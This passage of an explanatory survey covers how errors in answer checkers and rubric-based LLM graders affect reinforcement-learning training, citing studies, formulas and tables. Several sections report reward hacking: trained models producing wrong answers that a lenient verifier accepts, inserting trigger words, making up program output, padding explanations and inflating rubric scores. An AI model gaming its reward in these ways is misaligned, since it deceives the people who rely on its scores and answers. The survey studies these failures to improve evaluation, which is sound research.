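Gupta and Joshi report that an audit for *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of about 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based matcher were correct. This figure, which often appears in the literature, is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the matcher rejected (its false rejection rate). If a matcher accepts 1,000 answers, all correct, and rejects another 1,000, of which 385 are correct, its false rejection rate is 385 ÷ 1,385, or about 28%. If it accepts 4,000 answers, all correct, and rejects 1,000, the same 38.5% gives a rate of about 9%. The figure does show that a rejection from such a matcher is weak evidence of a wrong answer.

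### Adding a model to the matcher

One remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that immediately rewards any answer that passes the rules and has a small model judge the rest. The rules are reliable when they accept an answer, so the model runs only on the doubtful cases.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different verifiers. One hybrid verifier used a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another used the same model after further training to judge answers. During each run, the researchers regularly had Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 training problems and asked GPT-4o for a second verdict, which they call the oracle reward.

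| Verifier during training | Wrongly rejected answers recovered on the fixed set | Best average benchmark accuracy | Training reward compared with the oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | None | 55.0% | Close throughout |
| Rules and general-purpose model | 49% | 57.3% | Close throughout |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 62% | 55.6% | Far apart after about 450 steps |

The fine-tuned verifier was the more accurate of the two models on the fixed set. It recovered more correct answers, and 73% of its acceptances were right, compared with 68% for the other model. But after about 450 training steps, the reward it gave rose sharply without a similar rise in the oracle reward, which fell steeply towards the end. The model being trained had learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Its benchmark accuracy then collapsed, which the table doesn't show because it gives only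 the best point of each run.

The fixed set contained answers from models that had never trained against this verifier, so it measured how often the verifier fails on ordinary mistakes. Training, however, kept shifting the model towards whatever the verifier accepted. A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore measured on outputs that the trained model may no longer produce.

The general-purpose verifier may have been lucky. Separate tests used answers designed to fool it, and in several categories it accepted more than a fifth of them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find these gaps. They also tried a verifier called xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout the run. That is encouraging, but it is only one run, and the oracle is also a language model, which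 might not recognise every strange answer even though it agrees with people on ordinary ones.

Having a model recheck rejected answers doesn't always improve training either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the TinyV model to recheck answers that rules had rejected. For three of the four models they trained, average accuracy was 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than with rules alone, whereas Huang and colleagues had gained 2.3 points from a similar arrangement. The results may differ because Cai and colleagues rechecked only a small random subset of the rejected answers. All four models did worse with rewards from a model alone than with rewards from rules alone.

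### Verifier errors as noise

Cai and colleagues mainly wanted to correct for the errors mathematically rather than remove them. Let R be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let a be the verifier's false acceptance rate and b its false rejection rate, both assumed constant.

A wrong answer (R = 0) gets an observed reward of 1 with probability a, so its expected reward is a. A correct answer (R = 1) gets a reward of 1 unless the verifier rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 − b. The formula that gives both values is

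expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b)R.

On average, the errors therefore add *a* to every reward and shrink the reward gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. The added *a* makes no difference in GRPO because the software subtracts the group average. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8, so the gap is 0.7.

Solving the formula for R gives the correction:

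corrected reward = (observed reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

In the example, an accepted answer now gets (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.286 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 ≈ −0.143. The verifier accepts correct answers 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts wrong answers 10% of the time, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages match the true rewards, but the verifier still makes the same mistakes, and a wrong answer that it accepts now gets 1.286 instead of 1.

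The correction also amplifies chance variation when the gap is small. If both error rates are 45%, the gap is 0.1, and an accepted answer gets a reward of 5.5 while a rejected one gets −4.5. The rewards are still right on average, but it takes far more answers to average out the variation, and a small error in estimating a or b changes the rewards greatly.

A second problem in GRPO is that correcting the rewards before calculating advantages has no effect. In the group where the matcher rejected 12/36, the corrected rewards would be 1.286, −0.143, −0.143 and −0.143. Subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation gives +1.73 and −0.58, the same advantages as before. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

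They also propose a version that needs only the false rejection rate, b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The gap is still 0.7, so on average the model moves in the right direction, but in smaller steps. This version also avoids dividing by a small number.

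With artificial errors at exactly these rates, both corrections brought most models close to the results of error-free training. With a real rule-based matcher, Cai and colleagues estimated b during training from a second verifier's verdicts on the answers the matcher rejected. The second version of the correction then raised average accuracy by a modest 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected rules. These gains depend on the second verifier being right about the rejected answers it accepts.

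### The case that errors only slow learning

The size of the gap, 1 − a − b, has a name in statistics, Youden's index, and the usual symbol is J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the sign of J decides what training achieves. They describe a simplified model in which p is the probability of a wrong answer to a given problem:

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)².

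Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. So if J is positive, p falls towards zero, and the model eventually answers correctly however many errors the verifier makes. If J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and the model learns nothing. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

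According to this analysis, verifier errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their equations imply a longer delay late in training. With no false rejections, p eventually shrinks as 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any constant rate of false rejections, it shrinks as 1/t, so cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many when there are no false rejections.

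Gupta and Joshi's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks reproduced the change of direction at J = 0. But real training ends when the budget runs out, and the score a model has reached by then can depend on the kind of error as well as on J. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

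Other experiments with random errors had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the problems, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J is then 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Training in that study included a penalty for moving far from the original model, which can make training settle before it reaches the error-free result. More steps would then not eliminate the whole difference.

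A model can also appear to learn when the theory says it cannot. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. Some think a detail of the training method amplified habits the model already had. Others found evidence that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. The gains largely vanished on a newer test. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a verifier is good enough.

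### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Every wrong answer then has the same chance of being accepted, so the model cannot learn to produce a feature that makes wrong answers more likely to be accepted. *Systematic* errors depend on something else about the answer, such as its format, its wording or how close it is to the right number.

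Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of a model's wrong answers. If the errors are random, J is at least 0.98 − b, and training should work well. Now suppose the verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, and 2% of the wrong answers contain it at the start of training. The initial error rates are the same in both cases. But answers with that word always earn a reward, so training makes them more common. The false acceptance rate then rises, and the initial J no longer describes the verifier accurately.

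Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the exact answer, they could plant errors in the verifier and still track the model's true accuracy. When the verifier made no errors, training raised the accuracy of both models they used, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, from roughly 20% to 90%.

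| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects every correct answer in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
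| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

False rejections did surprisingly little lasting damage, even when the verifier began by rejecting nearly everything, because the models learned to avoid them. Qwen started answering in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that caused errors in the program for detecting English. Both models still had to answer correctly to earn a reward, so they went on to learn arithmetic once they could avoid the false rejections.

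False rejections never required the models to give up on correctness, but some false acceptances did. The results for "Certainly" and "python" differed because of the behaviour that went with each word. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, whereas a model that has learned to mention Python writes a program, doesn't run it and makes up the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

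Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*. They calculate each answer's advantage from its true reward, then average these advantages over the answers that contain the trigger. If the average is negative and the trigger is already common, rewarding the trigger makes the model worse and training tends to collapse. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to rise and then stop, because nearly every answer soon earns a reward. A rare trigger with a negative average usually disappears, because correct answers without it earn rewards more often.

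The initial false acceptance rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A likely explanation is that accepting errors on both sides still rewards guesses centred on the right number, while accepting them on only one side pulls the guesses away from it.

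All of these errors were artificial and strictly applied, on a single arithmetic task. Real gaps in a verifier may be harder to find or trigger reliably, so a model may never learn to exploit them, even when they are systematic. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems, and the false acceptances did not spread over 800 steps.

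### Testing a verifier before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for a way to predict the damage. In their task, a model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, which gives 124,416 possible cases. A program can therefore work out exactly which features were enough to determine each decision, and score an explanation on whether it cites those features and no others.

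The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against less demanding verifiers while the exact one scored every explanation in the background. One of the less demanding verifiers checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited eight features when three would do still passed. After 150 steps, the reward from this verifier was 0.940, but the exact verifier's score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact verifier raised its score to an average of 0.871.

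Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. The model already did this almost every time, so nearly all answers in each group got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The true score ended at 0.714. This verifier is the closest to ordinary answer checking. Its weakness here was that it stopped distinguishing good explanations from bad ones, not that the model exploited it.

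Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The sufficiency check did so in 20.8% of comparisons and the decision-only check in 50.4%, which is no better than chance. The researchers also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. Together with a short trial run, these two measurements indicated what kind of damage to expect. Among verifiers with the same rate of wrong preferences, those whose scores were too high on average did more harm.

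This result is more hopeful than the one from the arithmetic experiments, but the test worked partly because someone had thought to include padded explanations, as with other planted errors. The size of the damage was also hard to predict. In ten repeat runs, the sufficiency check always lowered the true score relative to exact training, clearly in seven, but by amounts the researchers could not explain.

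### Why the studies disagree

The three studies mostly agree once their assumptions are clear. Rad and colleagues' result assumes that a verifier has one error rate for all wrong answers and another for all correct ones. Egashira and colleagues also found that moderate random errors mostly cause delay, and Arunkumar and colleagues found that random noise weakened training without producing the padding they saw under the sufficiency check. The studies disagree about how often real verifiers have such uniform error rates. Matchers that reject a trailing full stop, or accept any answer within 0.01%, clearly violate this assumption.

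Rad and colleagues' equation allows for error rates that change over time and gives the direction of learning at each moment. When Egashira's verifier accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. J was then close to zero, and learning stopped, as the equation predicts. But nobody could have calculated this from the initial error rates. The equation also treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't be used to predict which kind will become most common.

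Corrections based on a and b have the same limitation. Cai and colleagues tested their two corrections outside the original assumptions, with a false rejection rate that varied by format from 5% to 45%. Training without a correction lowered the model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with either correction raised it above 31%. But according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. Even with the true error rates, the correction that needs only b also failed when errors in the stored answers matched the model's own mistakes.

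A separate assumption is that the checker's errors within a group are independent. GRPO compares each answer with the group average, so it helps if the other verdicts in the group are correct when one is mistaken. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, across 24,998 groups of eight answers. Under a standard formula, eight answers then carry as much information about the errors as roughly 1.7 independent ones (8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

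The reason could be that answers to the same problem tend to take the same form. If the right answer is an interval and the matcher can't read intervals, it will reject every correct attempt. But difficult problems could also have a higher error rate than easy ones, which would produce a correlation even if the errors were independent within each problem. Xin's data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

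Correlated errors are not necessarily worse for training. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When a whole group is reversed, the model learns the wrong lesson from that problem, but the rewards for other problems stay correct. Whether errors are independent matters for calculating how they average out, but it seems to affect the training outcome less than whether the model can learn to trigger a false acceptance.

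### What people have to check during training

The training reward can't distinguish real improvement from reward hacking, because a wrongly accepted answer and a correct one both score 1, so the reward can rise in either case. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during ordinary training is, in general, not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct ones.

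The proposed remedy is to audit some of the answers for correctness and add a correction based on the audits. If this correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's mistaken rewards, the model becomes less likely to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts and more likely to give correct ones. Experiments with simplified learning problems and one language model support the analysis. The auditor could be a person or a stronger verifier, but must correctly judge the answers that the ordinary verifier misjudges.

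Training keeps changing the model, so each audit soon goes out of date. In the arithmetic experiment with near misses, nearly all the damage to the verifier's reliability happened in the first 50 steps, and a check before training would have missed it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a more trustworthy reward alongside the one used for training. The evidence they survey is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

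Egashira and colleagues also used a trusted verifier more directly, letting it replace the faulty one at regular intervals. Using it for one step in ten prevented most of the early stops. Preventing the collapse took one step in two, which would save little if the trusted verifier were a person or an expensive model. In most of these runs, the models also kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Nobody could have told from their final accuracy that the faulty verifier was by then accepting almost everything.

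## Rubrics and principles written by people and applied by a model

An answer checker needs a stored answer, and many questions don't have one. For example, two doctors can give a patient different but equally good advice. People can still write down in advance what a good answer should contain and what it must avoid, and a language model can judge each answer against that list. The list may be a few general principles or detailed criteria for one question.

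### Constitutional AI

The usual way to teach a model to avoid harmful answers was to pay people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, often tens of thousands of times. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human verdicts about harm with about ten principles in plain language, which they called a constitution. The first stage of their method produces examples of better behaviour:

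1. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The model criticises its own answer according to a principle drawn at random.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the fault, then repeats the criticism and revision with other principles.
4. The researchers train a model on the final versions.

In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then wrote in its critique that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it revised its answer to advise against doing so.

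In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a *preference model* to score any answer, and its score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could make such comparisons, using 438 pairs of answers that the researchers had ranked. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned step by step, and came close to the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human verdicts. Crowdworkers then compared the assistants and preferred the new one to those trained on human verdicts about harm. Some of that preference may come from the crowdworkers' instructions, which told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older assistants were often evasive because earlier crowdworkers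 had rewarded evasive answers.

People still wrote the principles, the harmful prompts and a few worked examples, and they supplied all the judgments of helpfulness. They no longer judged individual answers for harm during training, so their supervision of harmfulness was indirect and relied on a very short specification.

Anyone can read a short specification, whereas nobody can summarise tens of thousands of verdicts. But a short specification leaves most of the interpretation to the model. One instruction, for example, is to find anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and people who agree with every word of that may still disagree about many particular answers. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and warn that automating the verdicts could obscure how a system reaches its decisions.

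Later researchers moved from general principles to rubrics, which are lists of separately checkable criteria specific to each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this development through medicine, science, the humanities and agents that use tools. A criterion such as "states the maximum daily dose" needs much less interpretation than "avoid harm", but somebody has to write new criteria for every question. Some projects now generate the criteria automatically. RubricHub, for example, derives them from reference answers. A person still has to review them, as with a formal statement written by a model.

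### How a rubric turns verdicts into a score

Suppose someone twisted an ankle yesterday, still can't put weight on it, and asks a model what to do. The table shows an invented rubric and the correct verdicts on two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the ankle may be broken and needs an examination | +8 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as numb toes | +5 | Not met | Met |
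| Advises resting the leg and keeping it raised | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses words that a layperson understands | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends walking on the ankle to loosen it | −7 | Not met | Met |
| Points earned | | 11 | 13 |
| Score | | 55% | 65% |

The score is the points earned divided by the 20 positive points available. The long answer scores higher, although it contains bad advice that the short one avoids. The verdicts are all correct, but the long answer's good content earns enough points to outweigh the penalty for the bad advice. If that penalty were 10 points instead of 7, the long answer would score 50% and lose. Whoever sets the points is therefore making a medical judgement that applies to every answer.

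A single wrong verdict can matter just as much. If the grading model overlooks the advice to walk on the ankle, the long answer gets 100%.

A rubric score means little without its formula, because different rubrics combine the same verdicts differently. Mahmoud and colleagues' general formula also awards points for avoiding a fault, and divides by the sum of all points regardless of sign. It would give the short answer 18 of 27 points (67%) and the long one 20 of 27 (74%). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria for each case, gives no credit to an answer whose coverage falls below a minimum that physicians helped set.

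### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 conversations about health. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed over a year, and licensed physicians wrote criteria specific to each conversation. *ClinConsensus* reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The conversations are simulated. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some were generated automatically and others came from people trying to find the models' weaknesses.

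In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, a model receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with an explanation. The model grades each criterion in a separate call, and a program then adds up the points. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%. The rest concern attention to context, communication and following instructions.

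OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with physicians' on the same answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Agreement between physicians is a sensible standard but not a very high one. Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement between models and human graders with *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Their models scored about 80 out of 100, which they place within the range of agreement between people on HealthBench and a similar test.

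Scores can also change with the grader. Inspect Evals graded all 5,000 conversations with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4.1. GPT-4o scored 32%, the same as in OpenAI's paper, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22% instead of 16%. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5% instead of 60% on a sample of 250 conversations, though the smaller sample could explain some of that difference. Anyone comparing two models should use the same grader for both.

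OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors who looked for weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, although it has published the data.

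OpenAI later said that GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher on both tests than the model it replaced. OpenAI also had physicians compare the model's answers with answers written by other physicians, and the physicians doing the comparison rated the model's answers higher. This comparison would be useful because it doesn't rely on a model to grade the answers. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI has not published any of these results for outside review.

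### Why raw agreement can flatter a grader

The simplest way to evaluate a grader is to count how often it agrees with experts, for example by having physicians and a model judge the same 100 criteria.

| | Model says "met" | Model says "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians say "met" | 80 | 5 |
| Physicians say "not met" | 10 | 5 |

The model and the physicians agree on 85 of the 100 criteria, but a program that always printed "met" would agree with the physicians just as often, because they judged 85 of the criteria to be met. The model's false rejection rate is only 6% (5 of 85), whereas its false acceptance rate is 67% (10 of 15). The false acceptances have little effect on overall agreement because so few criteria are unmet.

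*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement to expect by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the chance agreement, then

kappa = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c).

The model marks "met" in 90% of cases and the physicians in 85%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would mark "met" in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and "not met" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so c, the agreement expected by chance, is 78%. Their actual agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A grader that always marks "met" gets 0, and one that always matches the physicians gets 1. If both the physicians and the model marked "met" half the time, c would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

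Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated both measures for 21 models from about 541,000 verdicts. The models chose the better of two answers, as in the second stage of Constitutional AI. On JudgeBench, where one of the answers is objectively correct, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels 66.4% of the time. A coin toss would agree about half the time, and the model's kappa was only 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

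On another test, MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51. Much of this gap probably comes from the models' trouble with ties, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties and kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement at about a third, since there are three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie), and an agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of about 0.78.

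The models' ranking also changed with the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A good result on one kind of judgement is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several newer models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal every fault either. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time it saw the same pair, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a grader with no position preference would have chosen each position half the time. Judging one answer against one criterion avoids this problem because the grader sees only one answer.

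Other irrelevant details can still affect a verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to answers. On two of the three tests where they tried this, it affected the four models' verdicts more than rewording the answers did. The models were also less stable when scoring essays from 1 to 6 than when answering yes or no, which is an argument for simple criteria. Most of these tests used only ten examples, so the results are a reason to check a grader but can't show how often it fails.

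### Verdicts on research reports and coding runs

Grading is harder when the evidence is long. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of grading in this situation. Each of its 2,458 items consists of a model's output, one criterion and a human label saying whether the output meets the criterion. Of these items, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and 843 concern records of coding agents at work, which average about 49,400 tokens.

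Two groups of people labelled every item independently, which took about 500 hours in total. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

In one example, the agent had hidden instructions not to reveal passwords or similar secrets, and not to mention that rule to the user. When the user asked for a secret key, the agent refused, but explained that a rule against exposing secrets prevented it. The criterion was whether the agent had kept its hidden instructions to itself. The grading model wrongly judged that it had, because the agent had refused to give the key.

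The coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. By this measure, the grader that marks everything as met scores 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) ÷ 2, where J is Youden's index from the noise model of training.

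| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model in each column did about as well as the people. If anything, the comparison favours the people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their shared verdict became the reference label. These results support using strong models as graders, but an inexpensive model can be nearly useless, as Llama 3.1 8B was on the research reports.

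RuVerBench is easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective, impossible to verify from the evidence, or made up of several independent conditions. A company that uses its own rubric without such a review should expect more errors.

A decision based on many verdicts can be unreliable even if each verdict is usually right. If each of 11 verdicts has an independent 90% chance of being right, all 11 will be right only 31% of the time. This matters most if an answer must meet every criterion to pass. A total score is less affected because points wrongly given and points wrongly withheld partly cancel out, unless the grader is consistently lenient.

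Peng and colleagues found that some of the strongest models accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, while others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict with coding runs and lenient with research reports, so a grader that is strict on one task may not be strict on another.

The researchers also tested three common ways of adjusting a grader, using six models and a fifth of the items:

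- **Wording.** An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding runs by 11.8 points, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. In the research reports, no change of wording moved a score by more than 4 points.
- **Batching.** Asking about several criteria in one call saves money. It made little consistent difference for research reports, but with four or five criteria per call every model did worse on coding runs, often by 10 points or more.
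- **Voting.** Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped, mostly within the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The evidence is mixed, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding runs and still lost 9.2 points. A fifth of the coding items also contains only about 29 unmet criteria, so a few verdicts can move a score by several points. A change of wording should be tested on labelled examples before it is used, because a stricter instruction can make a grader less accurate.

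### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

When a rubric score becomes a training reward, the model may learn to exploit the grader's errors, as some models did with the answer checkers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two graders. They compared each grader's verdicts with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

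Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated the share of this new credit, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

| Grader and subject | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
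| Strong, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit from the weak grader was for improvements that the panel didn't find. The strong grader did much better, but at least one seventh of its new credit was still wrong by the panel's standard.

These percentages cover only criteria whose verdict had just changed, so they are not false acceptance rates. Such changes include a grader's random errors, so the rejected share could rise simply because real improvements had become rarer. Two other results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The weak grader's reward kept rising sharply after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving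 to the end.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the grader's mistake. The three main kinds were about equally common:

- The criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them (36.0%). In the ankle rubric, a grader might credit "resting the leg and keeping it raised" when the answer mentions only rest.
- The grader treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out (34.6%).
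- The grader accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim (29.4%).

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. People can prevent many mistakes of the first kind by splitting a compound criterion in two when they write the rubric.

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that didn't require one. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the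 end of training, so it gave no such warning.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better grader can't correct for what the rubric omits. To look for this fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers to medical questions before and after training with the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

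| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably caused this, because about 90% of their points were for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% were for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for correctness and omission fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

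This imbalance is hard to avoid because a physician can list five things a good answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might add. The ankle rubric has a penalty for one piece of bad advice, but none for recommending the wrong painkiller.

One limit of the experiment is that models generated its rubrics, which came from RubricHub. Physicians might have included more penalties. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are somewhat more balanced, with 76.1% of the points for including something and 22.5% for correctness or restraint. Language models also judged overall quality, and they may undervalue thorough answers. The researchers ran each training setup only once and did not test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

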